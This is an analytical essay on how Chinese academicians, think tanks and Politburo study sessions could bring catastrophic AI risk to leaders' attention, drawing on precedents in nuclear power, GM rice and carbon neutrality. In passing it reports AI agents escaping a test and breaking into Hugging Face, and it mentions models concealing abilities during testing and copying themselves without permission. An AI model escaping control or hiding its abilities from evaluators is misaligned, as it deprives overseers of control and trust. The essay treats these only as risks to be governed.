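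However, some members had been repeatedly proposing such an academy since soon after 1979. Even a request that threatened nobody and came from some of the country's most respected people could go unmet for more than a decade until a leader took it up.

### Reports about hazards

None of these letters asked the government to stop anything. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院, 2026) has published a volume of 33 of academicians' ordinary reports from 2020. Most ask the state to build, fund or promote something, such as computer chips, graphene, satellites or new ways of training scientists. Fewer than a dozen deal mainly with a hazard, such as floods, epidemics or farmland contaminated with heavy metals, and one calls for tighter regulation of assisted reproduction. The academy may have left more sensitive reports out of a book that anyone can buy, so the share of all its reports that deal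 with hazards could be higher.

In the opening report, a group led by the mathematician Peng Shige warns that financial technology has made risks harder to see and quicker to spread. By February 2019, police had investigated more than 380 online lending platforms for suspected illegal fundraising. The group also points out that local regulators rely on companies such as Ant Financial and Tencent for their monitoring systems, which makes these companies "both player and referee". It wants independent bodies to help with supervision.

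Much the same criticism applies to AI, where developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Peng's group proposes a new committee, a larger budget, research programmes and technical standards that would give China more say abroad, but it does not ask the government to slow the industry down. It also begins by praising Chinese companies for leading the world. An academician could present AI risk in the same way, and leaders would probably find it easier to accept. Such a report would be most useful if better supervision were enough to prevent a catastrophe, but it might never recommend delaying a powerful model, even if that were the only safe course.

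Another report in the volume recommends that the government create a national bureau for disease control, and in May 2021 the government created one very close to what the academicians had proposed. But Covid-19 had already killed thousands of people in China and shown the weaknesses of the existing system, and many other people were calling for reform. The academy's life-sciences division had earlier submitted a series of reports on AIDS, and many of its proposals also matched later national policy. In both cases the disease was already spreading when the scientists wrote.

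### Two disputes over restraint

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because scientists asked the government to hold back a technology it wanted. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new reactors while it reviewed safety. He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist and academician who had worked on China's nuclear weapons, then argued in public that the country was expanding nuclear power too fast. He especially opposed reactors at inland sites, where an accident could pollute rivers that supply water to millions of people.

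In October 2012 the State Council began approving reactors again but ruled out inland plants until the end of 2015, and in practice the restriction lasted longer. This gave He Zuoxiu much of what he wanted, but it is hard to tell how much he contributed to the decision. Fukushima had alarmed the leaders before he made his case, and they had already suspended approvals. Retired officials in Wangjiang, a county in Anhui province, were also campaigning against a plant planned across the Yangtze, and their county government took up the complaint. Nuclear engineers, including some academicians, insisted that inland reactors would be safe. The State Council could satisfy the critics fairly easily, because companies still had coastal sites to build on.

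In the dispute over genetically modified rice, by contrast, most of the academicians who signed letters wanted fewer restrictions. The agriculture ministry had issued safety certificates for two strains in 2009 but had not let farmers grow them commercially. In 2013, Chinese media reported that 61 academicians had written to the leadership to ask for faster progress. Opponents campaigned hard. In August of that year, Major General Peng Guangqian wrote in a national newspaper that the crops might endanger public health and China's control over its own food.

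That December, Xi told a conference on rural policy that China should be bold in researching modified crops and careful about spreading them. The ministry renewed the certificates a year later but still did not allow commercial planting of the rice, even though the 61 academicians had more scientific authority than their critics.

These two disputes show that Chinese leaders will sometimes accept restraint, even when eminent scientists argue against it. In both, much of the public was already afraid, and the leaders could wait without giving up the technology, since reactors went ahead on the coast and research on modified rice continued. The critics also had allies with their own interests, such as a county government that feared for its residents and nationalists who distrusted foreign seed companies.

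AI has fewer of these advantages. Many Chinese people use it and relatively few seem to fear it. Local governments compete to attract AI companies, and leaders who see a race with the United States would worry that delay could leave China behind. The nearest equivalent to keeping reactors on the coast would be to restrict one dangerous use of AI while letting other AI research continue.

### Whether standing protects a dissenter

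He Zuoxiu kept criticising nuclear policy for years, which partly supports the common belief that an academician can say things that would ruin a younger scientist. But he was disputing a technical policy on which officials themselves disagreed.

Wang Ganchang tested leaders' tolerance much more severely in May 1995, nine years after the 863 letter, when he and 44 other scientists and intellectuals signed a petition about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Xu Liangying drafted the petition and addressed it to Jiang Zemin and to Qiao Shi, who then chaired the national legislature and had once commented on the Antarctic letter. The signatories wanted the government to stop treating the protests as "counter-revolutionary" and to free people imprisoned for their beliefs or speech. Xu did not expect a response, according to the South China Morning Post's *June 4 verdict reversal urged* (1995).

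Higgins and Poole (1995) reported in *Atom bomb designer awakens trauma of '89* that the authorities quickly detained at least four dissidents and watched others more closely. The two reported no action against Wang Ganchang, who was 88 and may have had little part in organising the petition. In 1999, the year after he died, the state awarded him a medal for his work on nuclear weapons. His reputation probably protected him, but it did not help the detained dissidents. The party did not change its verdict on 1989.

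The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi had much less protection than Wang, who had signed one petition at the end of a long career in state service. Fang was also a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the vice-president of a university, but he had spent years telling students that human rights were universal, and many of them had listened. The party expelled him in January 1987 after a wave of student protests. In January 1989 he wrote an open letter to Deng calling for the release of the dissident Wei Jingsheng, and within a month other public petitions were circulating in Beijing. After the crackdown that June, the party named him as one of the "black hands" behind the unrest, and he went into exile.

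Academicians also depend on the state for their position. Wang Yangzong observes that they have little formal power but considerable informal power, because organisations invite them to judge projects and prizes to make the results look respectable. In 2022 a party commission chaired by Xi approved reforms that included rules on academicians' retirement and removal. Xi said that the title should again be a scholarly honour, which matters to academicians who have grown used to privileges. The reforms gave the authorities a clearer procedure for taking the title away, though there is no sign that Xi meant them to silence critics.

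Xi still wants scientists' advice and addressed academicians himself in July 2026. A private letter to him about catastrophic AI risk would be far less dangerous for its author than the 1995 petition was for those who signed it, especially if the letter proposed something the state could do. The danger would rise if the author published the letter or collected signatures, as AI researchers in other countries have done. Party officials might then regard the warning as an attempt to organise pressure on the leadership, however technical its contents.

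## Think tanks attached to the party and state

Experts at party and government institutes can warn leaders without seeming to campaign, because advising leaders is their job. They also depend on those leaders for their salaries, their promotions and many of their research topics. According to *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a study for the German research institute MERICS, a directory listed 1,928 active think tanks in China in 2022, most of them public bodies.

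### Whom each institute answers to

Grünberg and Stec sort think tanks by how closely the party and state control them. "Official" think tanks are units of the party or government. They have the most direct influence on policy and the least freedom, though their staff may argue fairly openly in private. "Semi-official" ones belong to universities, national academies or industry associations. They choose more of their own research, but the parent institution can veto their activities. Private institutes have the least influence and need a government sponsor to supervise them. The authorities forced one of the best known, the Unirule Institute of Economics, to close in 2019.

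| Institute | Answers to | What it submits |
|---|---|---|
| Development Research Center | State Council | Research for five-year plans, and studies that leaders order |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council | Research and internal reports on law, economics, politics and society |
| Central Party School | Central Committee | Internal serials, one of them only for central leaders |
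| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security | Analysis of foreign affairs and security |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technical standards, test results and policy reports |
| China Institute of International Studies | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Internal research and briefings on diplomacy |
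| University centres | Their university and its party committee | Internal reports, often through a local party committee |

The Development Research Center is the State Council's main source of policy advice. Its staff can get government data that outsiders cannot, and one of its former experts, the economist Liu He, became a vice-premier. A study of AI risk by the center would have a good chance of reaching the premier.

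The Central Party School has more direct access to the party leadership. Huang Haotao, then one of its vice-presidents, described its advisory work in an interview, *中共中央党校建设国家高端智库的实践与思考* (2016). The school's *Sixiang lilun neican* (Internal Reference on Thought and Theory) goes only to central leaders. The school also sets up project teams that can include outside experts and officials studying there, so an AI scientist could join one without working for the school. Cai Qi now runs both the school and the General Office, which may give the school's papers an advantage, though outsiders don't know how he treats them.

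University scholars can also have personal access to leaders. Wang Wen, who heads the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing, has briefed Xi, according to Grünberg and Stec. Leaders also order research from think tanks through written instructions, and sometimes want help with foreign material. Hu Angang, the economist who co-wrote the 1993 report on state capacity, has explained United Nations and World Bank reports to them. Someone could explain foreign reports on AI safety in the same way.

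### What the institutes have written about AI risk

CAICT has published one of the most explicit rankings. According to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, CAICT researchers released a 58-page report in November 2025 that weighed each risk by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave a "medium-low priority" to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work. They judged that it would be extremely severe but was unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they were already common. The researchers still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

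This is a sensible way for a ministry to decide where to send inspectors, but it suits catastrophic risk badly. A danger reaches the top of the ranking only after it has appeared in existing systems, when it may be too late to prevent. CAICT also made its ranking before July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models (NDTV, *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, 2026). CAICT's researchers might now consider loss of control more likely.

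They had much firmer evidence on cyberattacks. They tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. They rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Leaders who complain that academic advice lacks measurement would find these figures easier to use than a forecast about superintelligence.

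Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, went further, arguing in an academic journal that future superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He proposed giving the State Council legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou also led one of the two groups of scholars who drafted model AI laws, but he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

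CICIR treats AI as a matter of rivalry between states. In January 2024, its researchers warned that American controls on China's access to AI were creating an "intelligence gap" that could raise the risk of a military crisis (South China Morning Post, 2024). The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Because CICIR is under his ministry, it has more reason to report dangers from abroad than to ask whether a Chinese laboratory might cause one.

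University researchers have written the most about catastrophic risk. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), deputy director Xiao Qian writes that experts on both sides increasingly recognise that some risks are too large for any one country to handle. An earlier CISS collection, from March 2026, covers the misuse of advanced AI by terrorists and criminals. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence. Their advisers included a CASS philosopher.

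CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*) in AI. It distinguishes a system that stops working as intended from one that people can no longer manage. A leader could therefore take *shikong* to mean an ordinary malfunction.

*AI Safety in China* has reported that CAICT also belongs to CnAISDA, the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. All of the work described above is public. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these authors sent leaders a franker version, or whether the Development Research Center and the Party School have covered catastrophic AI risk in their internal papers.

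### From a rural research group to an official programme

The young researchers who began their rural fieldwork in 1980 formally set up the China Rural Development Issues Research Group in November 1981. According to Wang, they helped shape several of the "No. 1 documents", the central policy statements issued at the start of each year. The group began to split up in 1984. Some members joined CASS, some a State Council centre for rural research, and others a new institute under the commission for economic reform.

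The reform institute became the country's most influential think tank and remained so until 1989. The State Council's rural centre closed that year. Zhao Ziyang, the reformist leader who had sponsored much of this research, fell from power during the Tiananmen protests, and many of his advisers lost their access. Institutes that depended less on one man lasted longer. The Development Research Center, formed in 1985 from several State Council research centres, still exists. During the 1990s, ministries, state banks and universities set up their own policy institutes.

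Under Xi, the party tried to organise this crowded field. In January 2015 the General Offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued joint guidelines, which appear in English as DigiChina's *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015). The guidelines set a target of 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks and put all think tanks under "Party management". They also encouraged researchers to learn from disputes over policy, so the two offices evidently did not want complete agreement.

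The programme started in December 2015 with 25 members. The number fell to 24 in 2018, when the Central Party School merged with the National School of Administration, and rose to 29 in March 2020. Eight of the 29 are at universities. These figures come from *从国家高端智库建设谈高端科普智库建设* (2021) by Wu Xiaohua, who was a vice-president of the state planning commission's research academy.

The party's Publicity Department leads the programme, and a council assesses the members. Each member must have arrangements for internal governance, funding, sharing information and international exchange. It must also keep in regular contact with the officials who need its research. In return, it has its direct line to the General Office and gets money from the National Social Science Fund. It can spend this money on staff and bonuses, with no fixed limit on either.

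Under the 2015 guidelines, think tanks need permission to publish work that the party or government has assigned to them or that involves national security or scientific secrets. A study of how terrorists might misuse a Chinese AI model could easily fall under this rule. If it were not published, other specialists might be unable to correct its mistakes.

The Publicity Department also supervises the news media, and it expects member institutes to explain party policy at home and promote China's views abroad. The education ministry had already listed guiding public opinion as one of five functions in its 2014 plan for university think tanks. A researcher may therefore assure foreign visitors that China has AI under control, then write in a report that it does not. A critic inside the system could quote his public statements against him.

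Some Chinese academics saw early that the plan could make think tanks serve the party's interests more closely, and Menegazzi's *Independence and influence* describes an intense debate over whether it would. The pressure can be open. To join the database kept by CASS's evaluation institute, a think tank's head has to sign a pledge in the *AMI智库入库申报书* (2025) that the think tank has never had a major problem with public opinion or "ideological security".

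### What a written instruction is worth

Since 2013 the party has made advisory reports part of how Chinese academics earn promotion, grants and places in national talent programmes. Zhao and Xiao found that several research organisations pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that receives a written instruction from a member of the Standing Committee. That is most of a year's pay, since the average academic earned between 117,000 and 140,000 yuan in 2021. A report adopted by one of the two General Offices earns 15,000 to 30,000 yuan.

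Universities also give academic credit for reports. They may count a Standing Committee member's instruction on a report as equal to an article in a social-science journal ranked in the top quarter of its field. Adoption by the party's General Office counts as an article in a second-quarter journal. Since 2014, an instruction from a minister or anyone more senior has let applicants to the National Social Science Fund skip anonymous peer review. This replaces the judgement of other specialists with that of a politician, who may know very little about AI.

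Local officials also want credit for the information they send, because the General Office ranks local party committees by it and a low rank can harm a local leader's career. Academics may have written the reports behind as many as half of the instructions that Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Xiamen received, according to two of the people Zhao and Xiao interviewed. Officials in all three cities also have local technology companies to protect.

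The Central Institute of Socialism, which trains members of China's minor political parties, ties the size of its research grants to specific results. A team with a grant of 200,000 yuan must publish in a national-level periodical, bring out a book with a highly influential press, or prove that a central leader wrote an "affirmative" instruction on its report. Adoption by a department inside a ministry justifies only 50,000 yuan. The institute pays 60 percent in advance, so a team that received 120,000 yuan of a 200,000 yuan grant would have to return 70,000 yuan if its only result was adoption by a ministry department.

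Like the Guangdong institute's grants, these rewards discourage unwelcome conclusions. They also encourage short reports, though less directly. Zhao and Xiao describe the usual report as a brief account of a problem, with proposed solutions and a note of who could act. If a few pages can earn as much credit as a journal article that takes two years, an ambitious scholar will probably write many such reports and may never do the slow work that catastrophic AI risk requires, such as checking whether a model conceals its abilities during testing.

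Scholars at these think tanks will also choose subjects that leaders already care about. This discouraged work on AI risk while leaders showed little interest in it, but it could now encourage such work. In July 2026 Xi called for measures that keep AI "always under human control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Scholars can quote those words at the top of a report. Leaders may soon receive dozens of papers on the subject, most of them praising existing policies, and the General Office would have to find the few that contain something new.

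Zhao and Xiao think instructions have become harder to get. One interviewee told them that leaders were "becoming increasingly cautious", and the share of university reports that officials adopted fell from 53.5 percent in 2013 to 42.9 percent in 2018. But in 2021 the share was about half, slightly above the ten-year average. Officials had adopted far more reports by then, and each one probably mattered less.

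### Which experts officials listen to

*The Influence of Think Tanks in the Chinese Policy Process* (2009), by Xufeng Zhu, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua, draws on a survey of think tanks. Zhu found that institutes attached to the government influence policy mainly through their administrative links, while independent ones depend more on whom their leaders know. In another article that year, *Bureau Chiefs and Policy Experts in the Chinese Policy Decision-making Process*, he examined how personal ties (*guanxi*) with the officials who run government departments can give an expert influence.

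A CAICT researcher can therefore send a warning about AI up through his ministry even if nobody there knows him well, while a university scientist with better evidence may first need a friend in a department. A later nationwide survey by Zhu suggests that hiring a retired official does not generally help. Former officials did not increase a think tank's influence or income, and they weakened the personal networks of its staff.

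Zhu also argued in 2013 that experts' role in a policy change depends on how much specialist knowledge it requires and whether those who would lose from it are part of the system that decides. Limits on advanced AI require a lot of specialist knowledge, so officials need AI scientists to explain the technology, which gives the scientists a chance to influence policy. But the industry ministry and the cities with large AI companies would lose from such limits, and they also have a say in the decision. They can resist through internal government channels that the scientists can't use.

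These studies mostly concern ordinary policy and the officials who handle it, so they are weaker evidence about the rare decisions Xi makes with a few colleagues.

### The research behind the carbon-neutrality pledge

On 22 September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Many of China's climate experts were astonished. Most of those who had worked on earlier climate decisions knew nothing about it beforehand, according to Bloomberg News's *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020). The article draws on interviews with more than a dozen industry groups, environmentalists and government researchers.

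A small group of scientists at Tsinghua University spent more than a year modelling different ways to reach net-zero emissions, working with about a dozen government-linked think tanks. Xie Zhenhua, head of the university's Institute of Climate Change and Sustainable Development, supervised the group.

Xie, then a 71-year-old professor, had run the national environment agency until 2005, when he lost the post after an explosion at a chemical plant in Jilin province. He later joined the Central Committee and became China's chief climate negotiator in 2007. At first he fiercely defended developing countries' right to emit, but in 2014 he negotiated an agreement with the United States that helped bring China into the Paris Agreement. Officials of his rank normally give up their posts at 70, but the environment ministry made him a special adviser, and he submitted the proposal in that role.

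Bloomberg's reporters thought the proposal had probably reached Xi through Han Zheng, the vice-premier who oversaw the ministry and sat on the Standing Committee. Nobody has confirmed this. Xie said only that he had sent proposals to "relevant leaders and departments" and that the proposals seemed to have had some impact.

Environmentalists also played a part. Li Shuo, a prominent campaigner, had pressed Xie for years to support more ambitious policies. Xie could put such demands in the party's language, as when he told Bloomberg that the 2060 goal would help China become a "great modern socialist power", one of Xi's slogans. He could also discuss the goal in the technical terms of international climate talks.

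The plan also required only gradual changes to China's energy supply until about 2035. Change would then be much faster, with almost seven times as much solar power and nearly five times as much nuclear power. Two activists who had worked with Xie thought this slow start reduced opposition from senior officials. They said an earlier date for peak emissions would have provoked a backlash, since coal supported tens of millions of jobs.

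It is harder to say how far the research persuaded Xi. The Tsinghua scientists presented their roadmap a few days after his speech, so their research may have convinced him or given him a way to carry out something he already wanted. The roadmap also offered no specific path for its final ten years, according to Dialogue Earth's *Researchers unveil roadmap for a carbon neutral China by 2060*.

The work began before 2019. *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023) traces the influence of Chinese climate experts over three decades through the careers of the climate modeller Ding Yihui, the energy engineer and Tsinghua vice-president He Jiankun, and Xie. The experts' influence always depended on active support from the leadership. By the time Xie made his proposal, leaders had been hearing about climate change for most of their careers from people they knew.

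### What AI risk shares with the carbon case

Carbon neutrality was expensive, but much of the money would go to Chinese companies. According to Carbon Brief's *Influential academics reveal how China can achieve its ‘carbon neutrality’ goal* (2020), the Tsinghua institute estimated that even a less demanding path, compatible with two degrees of warming, would need investment of 100 trillion yuan between 2020 and 2050, or 1.5 to 2 percent of the country's output. That would pay for power stations, grids and factories. Safety tests for AI cost far less but create no comparable industry. China could also permanently lose sales and technical prestige by delaying a powerful model.

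The diplomatic gain from the pledge was easier to see. The United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, and European governments badly wanted a Chinese commitment. Tu (2020) argues that Xi made the pledge with the United States in mind and asked for nothing in return. A pledge on AI could bring similar credit, especially since Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on the subject, according to CISS's researchers.

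China could slow global warming a little by cutting its emissions even if the United States did not, but if China alone delayed its most capable AI models, a foreign one could still escape human control. Chinese state media also distrust American appeals for restraint. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China Daily called the proposals of three American AI leaders a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. An adviser would therefore do better to present a limit on AI as China's own idea.

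AI has no obvious equivalent of Xie, who had an institute to do the modelling, an official position, and probably a vice-premier to pass on the results. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has chaired CISS, perhaps comes closest. She knows the diplomats on both sides and has spoken abroad about "future AI risks", but as far as is known she has no ministry post from which to submit a national plan, and she is not a technical specialist.

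The evidence on AI risk also differs from the evidence on climate change. Chinese schoolchildren learn the science of global warming, and floods in 2020 affected more than 70 million people. Tsinghua's modellers could estimate what each path would cost. AI scientists can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have no accepted way to calculate the probability that people will lose control of one.

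Xie's slow start is perhaps the easiest feature for an AI proposal to copy. The proposal could set limits that apply only when a model passes a specified danger point, such as copying itself to outside computers without permission. Companies whose models were far from that point would have little reason to object. However, the carbon plan gave ministries 15 years before the hardest decisions, and an AI model could reach the danger point before ministries had agreed on how to test for it.

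## Politburo study sessions

A lecturer at a Politburo study session speaks to Xi and the other members in person and can answer their questions, while an expert who sends a report or a letter rarely finds out whether a leader has read it. However, the lecturer does not choose the subject, and party offices approve the text beforehand.

By July 2026 the Politburo had heard two lectures on AI, from Gao Wen in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. No other frontier technology had come up twice, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News pointed out in *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026).

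### From Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping

The sessions grew out of lectures that legal scholars began giving in the 1980s at Zhongnanhai, the party and government headquarters compound in central Beijing. Older leaders who had been imprisoned without trial during the Cultural Revolution wanted officials to learn some law. These leaders included Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, according to Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020).

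Hu Jintao widened the range of subjects soon after he became general secretary. The first session took place on 26 December 2002, when two law professors lectured on the constitution. Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still chaired the Central Military Commission. *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* (Saunders 2007) suggests that Hu stressed the constitution at that session partly to consolidate his own power.

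*The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart 2021) counts 77 sessions under Hu. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) lists the 87 lecturers at the first 43 of them. More than half worked at research institutes of the government, party or army, and 29 worked at universities. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supplied 14, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences only three. Lu's list includes a few officials, such as one from the banking regulator, although Gore describes every lecturer in Hu's first term as a scholar.

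Xi has relied more on officials to give the lectures. Gore counts 35 lecturers in Xi's first term who were not scholars, including ministers and provincial party secretaries. The usual number of lecturers per session fell from two to one, and some sessions had none. The Politburo went on a field trip instead three times between 2013 and 2021, first to Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing.

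Scientists' role in the sessions shrank less than these figures suggest. Gore also lists the 24 sessions between October 2017 and October 2020, 20 of which had a single lecturer. On a rough count, researchers gave 13 of those lectures, and officials or executives gave seven, mostly on party organisation, law and finance. The lecturers on specific technologies were all university scientists and academicians, as was Zheng in 2025.

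| Date | Subject | Lecturer | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Big data | Mei Hong | Beijing Institute of Technology |
| October 2018 | AI | Gao Wen | Peking University |
| October 2019 | Blockchain | Chen Chun | Zhejiang University |
| October 2020 | Quantum technology | Xue Qikun | Tsinghua University |
| April 2025 | AI | Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University |

The subjects have also shifted from economics toward security. Hart found that economics and finance took up 18 of Hu's 77 sessions but only nine of the first 74 under Xi, while sessions on security and the military rose from four to nine. Sessions on science under Hu usually dealt with broad strategy, whereas Xi has shown an interest in particular technologies. This makes a lecture on the dangers of one technology more plausible, especially if the lecturer presents the danger as a matter of national security.

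### Preparing a lecture

Lu's account of the preparations is the fullest available. It relies heavily on a 2007 Chinese magazine article that quotes General Office staff, so some details may have changed since.

A Politburo member can propose a topic from the policy area he oversees. The General Office, the party's commissions and other policy bodies can also propose topics. The Central Policy Research Office, which is separate from the General Office, then selects from these proposals. Hart thinks Xi probably gives final approval, which would let him veto a topic.

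Ding Xuexiang, who once ran Xi's office, is well placed to propose a session on AI risk. He belongs to the Standing Committee and directed the Central Science and Technology Commission when The Wire China profiled him in 2025, so he could have proposed one in either role.

Study sessions can cover hazards, as they did with workplace accidents in 2006 and food safety in 2007. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, a session on trends in science and technology also covered how to use science and technology against the disease. It is the only session on Lu's list with three lecturers, one of whom came from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers may have added him at short notice to a lecture they were already preparing. They could do something similar after a serious AI accident, but all these hazards were already harming people when the Politburo studied them.

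The Policy Research Office settles on a topic and passes it to the ministries concerned. They put together a research team and choose the lecturer and the main writers, subject to the General Office's approval. Sometimes more than one team drafts a lecture and officials pick the best. The science and industry ministries would probably have a say in any lecture on AI, and they have little reason to pick a scientist known for demanding limits on Chinese companies.

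The team usually has three months to prepare the lecture. Its members write it together, though in some cases the lecturer does not do the writing. The General Office and the Policy Research Office check the final text. Officials from these offices and the ministries then attend two or three full rehearsals, where they comment on the lecturer's volume, pace and tone.

Lecturers' recollections support this account. Qin Yaqing, a specialist in international relations, spent four months preparing a 45-minute lecture he gave in February 2004, and held several mock seminars beforehand. A professor who lectured on Marxist theory under Xi in 2013 said he had needed more than three months to prepare, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

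### In the room

A session normally takes place in a hall at Zhongnanhai, on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting or the day after. Members and other senior officials sit around an oval table in order of rank. The general secretary sits at one end, and the lecturer faces him from the other.

Under Hu, a session was supposed to last two hours, with 40 minutes for each of two lecturers, half an hour for questions and discussion, and ten minutes for Hu to sum up. Some ran much longer. One in December 2004, on the history of Chinese socialism, lasted more than three hours, including over an hour of discussion.

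Huang Zongliang, a Peking University professor who lectured to the Politburo in 2004, remembered hearing the members turn their pages at the same moment. They evidently had his text in front of them, so they would have noticed if he had added a warning that party offices had not approved.

The discussion is the least scripted part of a study session. Rehearsals may prepare lecturers for obvious questions, but officials cannot approve every answer in advance. After Qin's lecture, Hu asked the first question, about financial security, and later discussed it with him one-on-one. If a Politburo member asked an AI scientist whether people could lose control of the technology, the scientist could answer frankly.

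Xi often speaks longer than Hu did. The published text of his speech at his first session, in November 2012, runs to almost 7,000 Chinese characters. Gore estimates that Xi, who reads slowly, would have needed 45 to 50 minutes to deliver it. A speech that long would leave much less of a two-hour session for the expert or for questions.

Xinhua then publishes a readout, usually within a day. Alice Miller, a specialist in Chinese politics, found that each report on the first nine sessions named the subject and the specialists and described how Hu had related the subject to the party's current work. Saunders adds that Xinhua didn't release a summary of the lectures or details of the discussion.

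The format was much the same more than 20 years later. According to a readout translated in April 2025 by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, Zheng "provided an explanation" of AI and "offered work recommendations", and the members listened attentively and held a discussion. The readout then has six paragraphs on Xi's speech but does not include Zheng's recommendations. Xi's full speeches sometimes appear much later, as one from November 2015 did in August 2020.

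In a 2015 article for China Leadership Monitor, Miller described internal volumes that contain the lecture texts. If later volumes include the two AI lectures, officials with access can read what Gao and Zheng were allowed to say, but not the leaders' questions.

### Gao Wen

Gao is a computer scientist at Peking University and the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded AI institute in Shenzhen. He is a party member, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and advises the government on several national technology programmes. He has doctorates from Harbin and Tokyo. ChinaTalk's contributor calls the laboratory "military-associated", and in January 2025 the US government restricted exports to it. The state therefore trusts Gao, and his laboratory would gain from faster progress in Chinese AI.

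Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on 31 October 2018 on the current state of AI and how it was developing. In June 2021, he and six colleagues published a paper about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Gao is the paper's last author. Another author, Huang Tiejun, has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state research institute.

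They define AGI as a set of systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each kind. They believe developers cannot create AGI merely by improving narrow AI algorithms. They also associate AGI with consciousness, values and a worldview, and say it might have biological instincts.

The paper traces the danger to three sources. People may not be able to explain why a model behaves as it does, its algorithms or hardware may be unreliable, and it may develop an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. The paper proposes judging how dangerous a system is by assessing its abilities, motives and behaviour. This would help distinguish a system that could shut down a power station from one that also had a reason to do so.

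They recommend that, before anyone uses AGI, researchers verify the theory behind it, make its models interpretable, strictly limit its basic values and agree on technical standards. Once it is in use, developers should guard against safety problems that humans cause, select the system's motives and give it human values. The recommendations also include international cooperation and training more specialists.

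The Wire China describes the paper as influential and as a warning of potentially catastrophic consequences if AGI develops unchecked. Liu and colleagues write more cautiously in their abstract that humanity "might face significant security risks". There they propose mostly research, standards and training, and do not call for a halt to development.

Their emphasis on consciousness now looks like a weakness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous whether or not they were conscious. A leader who thought that loss of control required a conscious machine might wait too long to act. The interest in interpretability and motives is more useful, because researchers can study both in existing models.

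The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a consultation project on secure and *zizhu kekong* (roughly "independent and controllable") AI. Chinese officials generally use that phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the project's title did not necessarily refer to loss of control. Some of the paper's argument may also have reached leaders in the project's confidential reports.

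### Zheng Nanning

Zheng's main fields are pattern recognition and computer vision, which enables machines to interpret images. He has also worked on robotics and industrial automation. He earned his doctorate in Japan in the early 1980s. He was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and a chief scientist in the 863 Program, which began with the four scientists' letter to Deng. He also sat on the government's first expert committee on the spread of information technology.

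He has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that people have used technology to hold back society and "even cause disasters for humanity". He wants philosophers, lawyers and other scholars in the humanities to help deal with the risks, and he has urged scientists not to exaggerate or play down AI's progress.

These opinions are moderate and fairly general. Between 2016 and 2021, Zheng also named three major challenges for AI research, the last of which was to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. This goal is very close to what Gao and his co-authors listed as a source of danger.

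ChinaTalk's contributor describes both lecturers as vocal about risk and compares them to prominent Western scientists who warn about advanced AI. The comparison fits Gao better than Zheng. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the choice of Zheng. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a 2025 forum that Graham Webster edited for DigiChina, she called him an "old-school" researcher in areas that were no longer booming. To her, choosing him suggested that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments such as large language models.

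Both may be reading too much into the choice of Zheng, a senior academician with decades of state service. The organisers may simply have wanted somebody reliable who could explain AI to people with no training in it.

### What the lecturers may have said about risk

Gao's paper cannot show what he told the Politburo in 2018, because he published it more than two years later. He may have become worried only after the lecture. Even if he was already concerned, he may not have discussed risk, because his subject was AI's current state and trends and his audience wanted to know how China could catch up with the United States. Officials could also have cut a passage about risk before the first rehearsal.

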